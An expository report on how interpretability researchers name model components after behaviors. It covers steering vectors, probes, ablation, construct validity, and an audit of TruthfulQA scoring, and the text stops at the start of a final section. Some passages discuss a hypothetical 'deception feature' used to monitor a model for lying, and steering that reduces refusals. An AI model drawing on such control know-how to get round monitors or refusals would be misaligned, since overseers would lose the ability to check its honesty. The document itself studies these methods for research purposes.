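# Naming a model component after the behavior whose score it moves

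## How components come to be named after behaviors

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted the internal activity of the language model Alpaca along a chosen set of directions, which they called "truthful directions". Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, routinely name components after behaviors. They find an internal part that correlates with a score or changes it, then name the part after the behavior the score is supposed to measure, as in "refusal direction," "deception feature" or "reasoning neuron." In this report, a component is any internal part of a model that someone can measure or change, and a behavioral name is a name taken from a behavior.

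Such names are convenient, but they can lead readers to expect effects that the component doesn't have. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering along the truthful direction raised accuracy but did little to stop answers from flipping under user pressure. Someone who hears of a truthful direction would probably expect it to help when a user pressures the model to change a correct answer.

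### What there is to name

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers called activations (several thousand in a mid-sized model). Each layer revises the list, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. The letter h stands for the list at one layer and one token.

A neuron is a single unit that contributes one number, its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Raising or lowering that activation would shift the output toward or away from blue things. Most neurons are less specific, and many respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated.

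Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a head called an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier B, which is C, and makes C more likely to come next.

A direction is an arrow in the space of activations. If the activation h had only two entries, it would be a point on a sheet of paper, and (0.6, 0.8) would be a direction on that sheet. We measure how far an activation lies along this direction by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. The activation (5, 10) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, while (5, 0) scores 3. Directions matter because a model can represent a property along a single line through the space even when that property is spread over hundreds of neurons. Barez and colleagues consider this picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

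A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that produces a large stock of directions without anyone labeling examples first. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

where the f's are learned directions and the z's say how strongly each one is present. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalizes large or numerous z's, so nearly all of them come out as zero. Each learned direction, with its activation level, is a feature. To invent an example, the last word of "Sorry, I got that wrong" might come out as 4 times a feature that is active in apologies plus 2 times a feature that is active in first-person speech, and nothing else of any size. The words "apology" and "first-person" are not in the network, of course. A person or another model adds them afterwards. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that many different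 sets of directions can meet the training objective about equally well, so a low training error does not show that the features match the concepts people attach to them.

### From a contrast set to a name

Researchers usually begin with a contrast set, made up of texts with the property of interest and texts without it. For truthfulness, *DISCO* (2025) appends a correct answer to one copy of a TruthfulQA question and an incorrect answer to another. One question asks which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often reply "Gillette", but the preferred answer is "There is no objectively correct answer". Besides truth, the two answers differ in length, six words against one, and in whether they contain a negation or a brand. If such differences correlate with truth across the whole set, whatever the researcher extracts from it will also reflect them.

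Next the researcher runs the model on every text, records the activations at some layer (often at the last token), and averages each group. The difference of means is

v = mean(with) − mean(without)

Suppose again that activations have two entries, and that they average (4, 2) for texts with the property and (1, 3) for texts without it. Then v = (3, −1). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that several methods with different names, including the published refusal direction, are based on this same vector, apart from its length.

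The same subtraction gives a vector for option letters if researchers sort the activations by which letter the model is about to favor, because nothing in the formula is specific to truth or refusal. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes such a vector, which shifts the model from favoring one answer position to another.

Then comes the intervention. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

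h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. With the v above and α = 2, the activation (2, 2) becomes (8, 0). In ablation, the researcher removes a component instead. A neuron can simply go to zero or to its average value. For a direction, the usual method is to subtract whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

The activation (2, 2) becomes (0.8, 2.4), which has nothing left along v.

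Finally, researchers run the model on a benchmark with and without the change and use a scoring rule to convert its answers into a number. For open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the usual score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, with a trained judge model labeling answers for both properties. Steering papers such as *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) still use this score.

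If the score goes up, the researcher should first check that an arbitrary intervention would not have done the same. This check, called the random control, repeats the intervention with randomly chosen directions or components of equal size. On the model LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found that a random direction raised the score from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the difference of means raised it to 42.3%, so the choice of direction mattered. The control doesn't show what the intervention changed in the answers, but researchers usually name the component after the behavior at about this point.

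Researchers also name components by collecting the texts on which a neuron or feature is most active and describing what those texts have in common. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) covers methods that automate this for neurons, attention heads and SAE features. A name found this way describes what activates the component, and claims about what the component does need separate evidence.

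### Probes, which only read

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A linear probe learns a direction w and a constant b, computes w · h + b for an activation vector h, and outputs yes if the result is high enough. Li and colleagues trained one probe per attention head to tell true from false answers, and the probe on the best head reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

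A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not much more. Barez and colleagues give two reasons for caution that apply directly to naming. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the label, and later layers may never use the information.

Geometry also gives a reason to distinguish detecting a concept from steering with it. A good classifier gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot, because that variation blurs the boundary between classes. The difference of means ignores this variation. Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous range of directions between these two extremes, using each as both a probe and a steering vector. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of model,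 layer and concept. A single layer can therefore contain one direction that is best for detecting truthfulness and another that is best for increasing a truthfulness score, and either could be named the "truthfulness direction". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also found that the directions separating true from false statements depend heavily on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt, whereas the phrase "the truth direction" implies that there is only one.

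### Necessity and sufficiency

Steering shows what happens when someone adds something to the model. It says little about how much of the model's ordinary behavior runs through the component. Two quantities, which Barez and colleagues define for any component or set of components, address that:

necessity = 1 − (score with the component removed / normal score)

sufficiency = score with everything else removed / normal score

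To "remove" a component is to replace its activations with reference values, such as averages. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. If it refuses only 20 with the component removed, the component's necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the refusals disappeared. If it refuses 32 when only this component is left active, the component's sufficiency is 32/80 = 0.4. The two figures need not add up to one. A single neuron is unlikely to have high sufficiency, and researchers mostly look for it in larger sets of components.

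A low necessity score does not prove that a component is unused, because another pathway may take over when it is removed. The score can also be low even when removing the component reduces the model to guessing. On a test with two options, where guessing earns 50%, a drop from 90% to 50% gives a necessity of only 0.44. Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" more loosely, for any intervention that shifts the output on average, which is a much weaker requirement than preserving the behavior with everything else switched off.

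Both formulas have a more basic limitation. They divide one benchmark score by another, so if the score responds to something other than the behavior, the necessity and sufficiency values will too.

### Three things a behavioral name can mean

The phrase "refusal direction" can mean that the direction predicts refusal, so activations lie further along it when the model is about to refuse. It can also mean that the direction changes refusal, so pushing activations along it makes the model refuse more often. Or it can mean that the direction represents refusal, in the sense that the model itself uses it to keep track of whether to refuse.

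Joshi and colleagues separate the first two by the kind of evidence each needs. A researcher who observes that activations correlate with refusals can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but needs to intervene to say that a change there alters refusal under the tested conditions. They call a steering vector that works a "control handle" and hold that it is not yet proof of an internal variable for the concept. The vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut, changing the score without changing the behavior the score is meant to measure.

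*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about some feature of the world or the input; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behavior that holds up when circumstances vary a little; and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and also about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but a traveler uses it only to get around, so it represents the streets and not the ink. Someone could also use the map to mop up spilled milk, but that effect would have nothing to do with the information it carries about Toronto. A steering vector might similarly affect the output in a way that is unrelated to what the direction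 normally does.

It is often hard to tell which meaning an author intends. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attributed this to unsettled terminology rather than bad experiments, which seems fair. Li and colleagues said they had no mechanistic understanding of what their intervention does to the model's representations.

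The weaker meanings are also legitimate. A monitor that flags suspicious activity needs a component that predicts it, and someone who wants fewer refusals needs a component that changes how often the model refuses. Problems arise when people treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

### How a component can move a score

Between a component and a benchmark score there is always at least one further step:

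component → intermediate property of the answers → score

The intermediate property may be the behavior in the name. It may also be something much duller.

A component might raise a truthfulness score only because it shortens answers. For example, a judge might mark an answer false if any sentence in it is false. If each of a model's sentences independently has a 90% chance of being true, its five-sentence answers pass 59% of the time and its one-sentence answers pass 90% of the time. A component that only shortened answers from five sentences to one would raise the score by 31 points without making each sentence more likely to be true.

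Format can have effects of a similar size. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 0.20 to 0.64 without any change to the model's internals. The prompt had asked for step-by-step work with the final number on its own line in a fixed format, and the paper attributes the gain to answers that the scoring program could parse. A component that made the model format its answers this way could raise the same score, and researchers might be tempted to name it a "reasoning direction".

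Label preference is perhaps the simplest case. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of the questions on a test, a component that makes the model say yes to everything raises a guessing model's score from 50% to 70%. A simple control can test for this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted concept vectors into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Because the vectors might just have been turning "no" into "yes", the paper also tested them on unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The rate of yes answers did not go up.

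Other intermediate properties are harder to spot by reading the output. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a steering vector to favor correct answers and applied it, unchanged, to different questions. The vector favored whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. This fits a property something like "prefer what was already likely", which would look like a push toward correctness on any benchmark where the model's most probable answer is usually right.

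A name can still be appropriate when a component moves the score through an intermediate property. A component that made a model check its arithmetic would move a mathematics score this way, and few people would object to calling that reasoning. The case is less clear for a component that makes a model decline to answer more often. Li and colleagues observe that a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "no comment" to every question, which is why the standard TruthfulQA number also counts informativeness. Whether such a component deserves the name "truthful" depends on whether truthfulness includes declining to answer, which can't be determined from the score.

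## Deciding what a behavioral name claims

As long as nobody has said what a word like "truthful", "reasoning" or "deception" covers, almost any result is compatible with it.

### UNDERSTAND and G0034

AI researchers ran into this problem fifty years ago with programs they wrote by hand. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized programmers for calling parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, labels he called "wishful mnemonics". A loop called UNDERSTAND runs the same way under any other name, so the label is no evidence of understanding. In a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott accuses such a programmer of begging the question "until proven innocent" and of misleading many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott recommends calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether anyone accepts that it implements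 some part of understanding.

A sober label can still be informative. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes McDermott's complaint that this name for an early puzzle-solving program "caused everybody a lot of needless excitement and distraction". McDermott would have called it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher, which is ugly but describes how the program works and can be checked against the code. Researchers face the same choice when they name components of language models. "Feature 2817" (an invented number) makes no claim, while "Feature active on accusations of lying" describes an observation. People remember "Deception feature", which claims more than either.

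*Truly Part Of You* describes a similar test, in which someone scrambles the suggestive names in a program and sees whether another person can work out what they refer to. Nobody can if the program's only connection to apples is the word APPLE. A feature from a trained model is easier to identify without its name, because there is a record of which texts activate it and what happens when someone steers with it. A second researcher could look at that record with the label removed and write down their own. If they choose a different label, such as "courtroom drama", the first researcher learns before publishing that the original may not fit.

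Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to the names of tests. Researchers have called benchmarks "Reading Comprehension" or "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when models exceeded the human scores, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell objects that the tests covered only narrow versions of these skills and that many allowed shortcuts. Wishful naming can therefore happen twice for a component, first when someone names the test and again when someone names the component that moves the test's score.

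### Networks of predictions

Psychologists have a similar difficulty because they can't observe anxiety or reasoning ability directly. They call such a property a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct in its name. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced the concept in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after an American Psychological Association committee had tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test.

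On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. (Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network* that "nomological" means "lawful".) Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this to reasoning, using a theory of human abilities. People who reason well should be able to continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, solve syllogisms and plan several steps ahead. They should also tend to have good working memory, though their emotional intelligence could be high or low. If scores on a "reasoning" test fit this web, the name has some support, even without a definition of what reasoning ultimately is.

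When scores don't fit a theory's predictions, it is hard to tell why. Freiesleben gives the example of a model that scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The test may be bad, the theory may hold for people but not for language models, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since machine learning researchers are still developing ways to validate their tests. Researchers face the same doubts when a component they have found doesn't behave as predicted.

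To apply this to a "deception feature", we first need to define deception. Suppose it means giving someone a false belief, either by stating something the model has the information to recognize as false or by leaving out something that matters. This definition excludes three similar behaviors. An ignorant model says false things but lacks the information to recognize them as false. A model writing a short story says false things that mislead nobody. A model summarizing a fraud trial describes deception but doesn't deceive anyone.

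### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A network of this kind doesn't include a procedure for testing it. According to Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, that was part of the reason Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed their method in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure several constructs, each in several ways, and compare all the correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not also pick up constructs it should exclude.

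Here is an invented case. A researcher has several hundred conversations and two features, one labeled "deception" and the other "fiction". People also rate each conversation for how deceptive the model was and how fictional the text is. The correlations come out like this:

| | Deception rating | Fiction rating | "Fiction" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" feature | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| "Fiction" feature | 0.20 | 0.60 | |

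The 0.50 correlation with the deception ratings is convergent evidence, but the feature follows the fiction ratings almost as closely, which a researcher who had collected only deception ratings would probably miss. If the two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.10, overlap between deception and fiction in the conversations can't explain much of the feature's correlation with fiction. The feature may respond to all kinds of made-up statements. The 0.70 correlation between the two features also needs care, because two measurements of the same kind can agree for reasons unrelated to either construct. For example, both features might be more active in long conversations.

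Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Interpretability researchers who borrow psychology's vocabulary could easily neglect validation too.

### Existence, causes and uses

On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and changes in it cause changes in the scores. He says a web of correlations is not enough, "no matter what their size", in a line that Freiesleben quotes.

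A deception feature may be part of what produces deception, in which case removing it should make the model deceive less. Or something else in the model may produce the deception, and the feature may activate as a result. Suppressing the feature would then not reduce deception. A third possibility, which Joshi and colleagues raise for refusal, is that earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the behavior. For example, an instruction to play a villain might both activate the deception feature and lead the model to lie. The feature would then predict deception only when the model was playing a villain.

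The educational researchers Samuel Messick and Michael Kane take a different approach, the inferential account. They ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Suppose an auditor uses the deception feature to choose which transcripts a person should read. The auditor only needs evidence that the chosen transcripts contain more deception than a random sample would. If a company uses the same feature, under the same name, to declare its model honest whenever the feature is inactive, it must show that the model rarely deceives anyone at those times, which takes far stronger evidence.

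Recent frameworks for validating AI benchmarks have mostly followed the inferential account, and some add networks to it. Freiesleben argues that the network should come first. The inferential account gives little help in deciding what a word like "reasoning" means, and critics find it too broad because it makes even the ethical consequences of using a test part of validity. The causal account assumes real internal attributes, which is hard to defend for language models. Networks are also more practical here than in psychology, because researchers can run one model on many tests, while psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs.

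This is a good argument about benchmark scores, but it only partly applies to components. Questions about causes are much less speculative for components, because someone naming one can intervene inside the model, while a benchmark score reflects only its outputs. Freiesleben anticipates this reply and answers that interpretability has mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and has not robustly connected internal structures to complex capabilities. That seems a fair reason to be more suspicious of a "reasoning neuron" than of a "Golden Gate Bridge feature", but not to leave causes out of the definition. Freiesleben notes that other writers treat the three accounts as complementary, which is probably the most useful approach for components. The network supplies the predictions, interventions test the causal ones, and the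 intended use determines how many have to hold.

### The predictions behind "deception feature"

The definition above leads to roughly these predictions. The last column uses the three meanings of a behavioral name: the component predicts the behavior, changes it, or represents it.

| Prediction | If it fails | Needed if the name means |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is more active when the model states a falsehood it would correct in a neutral setting than when it is merely ignorant | The feature may respond to any false statement | predicts, represents |
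| It is active for false claims and for misleading omissions, in several formats and languages | The name is too broad | predicts, represents |
| It is inactive when the model writes fiction or describes other people's lies | The feature may respond to the topic of lying, or to invented content | predicts, represents |
| Raising it makes the model deceive more and lowering it makes the model deceive less, on tests that played no part in choosing it | The effect may belong to the original test | changes, represents |
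| Lowering it leaves factual knowledge, answer length and willingness to answer about the same | The model may deceive less because it says less | changes, represents |
| When the model deceives without any steering, the feature is active, and removing it prevents some of the deception | The feature may be a handle that the model doesn't normally use | represents |

A different definition would change the rows. Many people would use "deception feature" for a feature that represents the concept of deception, whoever is doing the deceiving. Such a feature should be active when the model reads a novel about a con man, which is close to the opposite of the third row. Two researchers with different definitions could get the same result from the same experiment on the same feature and disagree about whether it supports the name. They could settle the disagreement by saying which kind of feature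 each was looking for.

None of these rows supports a claim about a single answer, such as "the model lied to this customer because of the deception feature". Joshi and colleagues treat claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt as stronger claims, which average effects do not establish. Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 prompts, and on 20 after someone lowers the feature. Lowering it may have stopped 20 lies, or stopped 25 and caused 5 new ones. The average is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether lowering the feature would have stopped the lie to this customer.

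### How much the name has to mean

Someone who just wants a model to lie less may find that table excessive. On an operational view, "deception feature" is short for a measured effect, such as "the feature that halved the score on this deception test when we lowered it". The short name is useful because no one can remember thousands of features by number. Anyone can repeat the measurement, but it is much less clear how to verify what a model represents. Doctors are similarly right to prescribe drugs that work before anyone understands why they work.

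The operational view seems right for control under the tested conditions. A steering vector that reduces lying in a company's own application, with no serious side effects there, is useful whatever it is called. Joshi and colleagues describe a movement called pragmatic interpretability, whose supporters improve their methods against measurable proxies and do not insist on explaining the model's behavior. Joshi and colleagues want more than that, but they acknowledge the movement's successes: steering vectors can induce refusal, probes can predict sentiment accurately, and concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play.

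Mitchell considers a similar defense, that words like "read" and "understand" are harmless shorthand among experts, and answers that such shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. An IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds shows how freely people use such words, but not that the words changed anyone's beliefs.

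A more serious problem is that people rarely keep to the shorthand. If "deception feature" means only that lowering the feature halved the score on one test, then that result gives no reason to expect the same effect on a second test, and not finding it there is no evidence against the name. Yet people say "deception feature" rather than "test A feature" largely because they expect the effect to carry over. Using the feature as a monitor in a new setting relies on a prediction that goes beyond the measured effect. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal: showing that an intervention works under tested conditions does not establish that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

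Realists think the name should describe what is in the model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a valid mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities within the model, trace a causal chain from cause to behavior, and make predictions that could turn out false. Any list of numbers of the right length is a direction, so the existence of one is trivial. Realists want to know whether the rest of the network uses the direction to carry information about deception. If it does, we can understand why a feature found on one test would also matter on another, which would be luck without some such structure.

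Realism also favors bold names, at least when they are right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the accuracy of an explanation as the probability it gives to the observed data. Suppose one researcher predicts that a feature will be active in 90% of deceptive answers, while another calls it "deception-related" and will commit only to 50%. They find the feature active in nine of ten deceptive answers, which we treat as independent. The probability of this exact sequence of results is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, under the bold prediction and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the vague one, so the evidence favors the bold prediction by a factor of about 40. If the feature had been active in only five, the evidence would have favored the vague prediction by a factor of about 165.

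A researcher can always rescue a failed name by adding exceptions, so that the feature becomes a deception feature "except in recipes and legal documents". To discourage this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity

Adding an exception makes the explanation more accurate on data the researcher has already seen, but also more complex. If every new batch of texts requires another exception, the word "deception" adds very little to the explanation.

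The realist view also has a problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two research teams studied the same fairly simple algorithmic task and produced two explanations of the same model that both looked valid but described contradictory mechanisms. An operationalist could keep both explanations as long as both were useful, but a realist has to say that at least one is wrong and find an experiment that shows which. Usefulness alone can't decide the matter, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi do count success on later practical tasks in an explanation's favor.

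English may have no word for what a component does, though operationalists and realists both tend to assume it has one. Nothing in training requires a model to divide up the world as English does. A model might have a single mechanism for statements that depart from what the reader expects, active for lies, jokes, plot twists and surprising facts. "Deception" would describe part of its activity and "humor" another part, but no ordinary word would cover all of it. Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human concepts onto "alien" structure and suggest that researchers may need to coin new words.

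They also explain that researchers could overlook such a structure because they can only distinguish properties they have seen vary separately. For example, if every deceptive text in a contrast set is also hostile, researchers would not notice a mixture of deception and hostility that has no English name. Finding an English description easily is little reassurance, since Joshi and colleagues note that automated descriptions of features can score well even on random structure.

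A new term, though, means nothing to readers until someone writes down what it predicts, and by then the researcher has done most of the work that a familiar word would have required. Freiesleben would start from human concepts because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in the human way whatever the researchers intend, while allowing that the network for language models may end up looking different. That seems a sensible place to start. But if the network does end up looking very different, the old word will mislead readers, who will still interpret it in the human way, and the researcher should switch to a description or a new term.

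### Which disagreements an experiment can settle

Suppose lowering a feature halves a model's score on a test where it can lie about its sales figures. A realist who calls it a deception feature should expect lowering it to also affect the score on a test about hidden conflicts of interest, without any new tuning. An operationalist who means only the measured effect makes no prediction about the second test. Someone who doubts that any familiar word fits should expect the feature to matter for some lies and some jokes but not others, and should expect the same pattern on fresh examples. If the pattern didn't have to repeat, noise would explain the result just as well, and "alien structure" could excuse any failed prediction.

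Experiments can also test whether a feature that is useful for steering is part of how the model normally works. If the feature is inactive whenever the unsteered model lies, and removing it changes nothing, the realist is wrong about this feature, unless another pathway took over after the removal. The operationalist can still use the feature to reduce lying.

No experiment could settle some other disagreements. Even if all six predictions in the table held, one researcher might say that the model represents deception, while another might say only that the feature reliably predicts and controls deceptive answers, and that talk of representation adds nothing. Both would expect the same result from every test proposed so far, so they would disagree only about which phrase to use. Part of the dispute between the accounts of construct validity is like this too. Freiesleben points out that if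 defenders of the causal account identify a capability with the behavior itself, they describe constructs much as people who use networks do.

Whether omissions count as deception is also a matter of definition, but the choice affects which experiments can test the name. Suppose a feature is active for false claims and inactive for misleading omissions. A researcher who counted omissions as deception beforehand has to narrow the name to something like "false-claim feature", while one who left the definition open can decide after seeing the result that omissions aren't deception and keep the name "deception feature".

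## Checking that the score measures the behavior: truthfulness and deception

A careful definition of "truthful" doesn't help if the test measures something else. Much of the evidence for truthful directions comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which is also used to support the labeling of some features as "deception". How TruthfulQA awards points therefore matters to both claims.

### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

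*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help. This is an imitative falsehood, the paper's term for a false answer that a model is likely to give because it is common in the training text. Larger models, which imitate their training text better, generally did worse on the test.

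Lin and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose. They tested a first batch on GPT-3, threw out the questions it consistently got right and kept 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them. In the resulting set, the tempting answer is usually wrong, and the right one is often some form of "no, that's a myth".

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment", "I don't know" and true statements that don't answer the question all pass. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 generated "You smash a mirror", while the largest generated a prediction of seven years of bad luck. The smallest model's answer is truthful but fails on informativeness, which is scored separately by whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

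This definition is defensible, since a witness who declines to answer hasn't lied, but it combines two different behaviors in one percentage. The best model in the original tests, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing GPT-3's prompt greatly affected the share of truthful answers but had little effect on the share that were also informative, so the better prompts seem mainly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

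Steering papers such as *WAQS* (2026) report the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers. This product can exceed the percentage of answers that are both. For GPT-3, 58% of answers were truthful, but only 21% were both truthful and informative. Nearly all of its false answers, which made up the other 42%, were also informative, so 63% of its answers were informative overall. The product is therefore 0.58 × 0.63, or about 37%, instead of 21%.

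Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 as a judge, and it matched human labels of truthfulness 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen. The test also has a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made true and false answers. Lin and colleagues wrote that a high score would not show that a model is truthful in specialized fields, and the test leaves out long answers and extended conversations. They also intended it for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that showing a model some examples first would make it look more truthful than it is.

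### How Inference-Time Intervention raised the score

In 2023 Li and colleagues found that probes on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own written answers. They set out to close that gap.

They built the probes from TruthfulQA's 5,918 ready-made answers, kept the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model generated, steered the output of each head along v, its difference of means between true and false answers:

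output′ = output + ασv

Here σ is how much activations typically vary along v. They set the strength α to 15 after trying a range of values.

The table gives percentages before and after the intervention. Dividing the published product by the truthful share gives the informative share.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
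| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Uninformative answers explain little of the gain in truthfulness. Alpaca's share of truthful answers doubled while its answers stayed almost as informative, and Vicuna gained 33 points in truthfulness while losing about nine in informativeness.

The multiple-choice results are more puzzling. The questions are the same, and a more truthful model should also rank the true ready-made answers higher, but LLaMA-7B's accuracy barely changed. Multiple choice may be a coarse measure, since accuracy changes only when a true answer overtakes the false ones. Or the intervention may mostly affect how the model phrases its own answers. Either way, the two methods of measuring truthfulness agree less than we would expect from the name "truthful direction", so the convergent evidence is weaker than it seems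 from the headline number.

Stronger steering brought more replies of "I have no comment", and past a certain strength the product of truthfulness and informativeness fell. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found a similar trade-off in LLaMA2-7B-chat, where truthfulness kept rising with strength while informativeness dropped. The paper explains that the model "internally encodes more truthfulness" and so gives truthful answers that lack information. This assumes that the component represents truthfulness, but one that only made the model less willing to commit itself would produce the same two curves. Multiple-choice scores also rose, but this is only weak evidence against that reading, because "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some of the questions.

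Li and colleagues cautiously took their results to suggest that a model may represent how likely something is to be true even while it says something false. They stressed that TruthfulQA covers one aspect of truth, avoiding common misconceptions, and they considered tests on other datasets the most important next step. They also applied the same directions, without new tuning, to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are small but probably the best evidence in the paper that the directions involve more than TruthfulQA's particular kind of answer. However, GPT-4 wrote the false options for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so true and false options may have differed in style there too.

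### Telling right from wrong without the question

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for such differences in TruthfulQA itself. They used its current version, which gives one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. (TruthfulQA's creators released it in 2025, after other researchers had shown that test-taking tricks worked on the old multiple-choice format.) For each answer, they computed six surface features: number of negations, whether it opens with a negation, amount of hedging, number of words, word length and word variety. A logistic classifier, which is little more than a weighted sum, labeled 69% of the answers correctly from these features alone, without seeing the questions.

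The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.715, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most of the classifier's improvement over guessing came from the two negation features, without which the AUC fell to 0.592.

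Namjoo and colleagues then pruned the benchmark. For each pair, they found the features on which the correct answer differs from the incorrect one in the way typical of the dataset, for example by containing more negations. They multiplied the size of each difference by the classifier's weight for that feature and added up the results. With invented numbers, a pair with a negation gap of 2 (weight 0.8) and a length gap of 1 (weight 0.1) would get 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.7. They deleted the pair with the highest total, refitted the classifier and repeated this until the AUC was no higher than 0.53, then put back whatever pairs they could without exceeding that limit. This left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528. Random subsets of the same size stayed at about 0.715, so the smaller test size can't explain the drop.

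A classifier with access to a model's activations could in principle ignore style and use something better. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues made 131 new pairs about similar misconceptions with the styles swapped, so that the false answers were long, hedged and opened with negations, while the true ones were bare positive statements. They trained classifiers on nine models' internal representations of TruthfulQA's answers. Five of the nine did worse than guessing on the swapped pairs, and the one that used Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer only 27% of the time. Training on the 476 pruned pairs instead raised that classifier's accuracy to 45%, still worse than guessing, and significantly improved four others. The choice of training set made little difference on another 131 pairs, for which the language model that wrote the answers was told to write naturally, without shaping them for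 or against the surface features.

### What the audit means for earlier steering results

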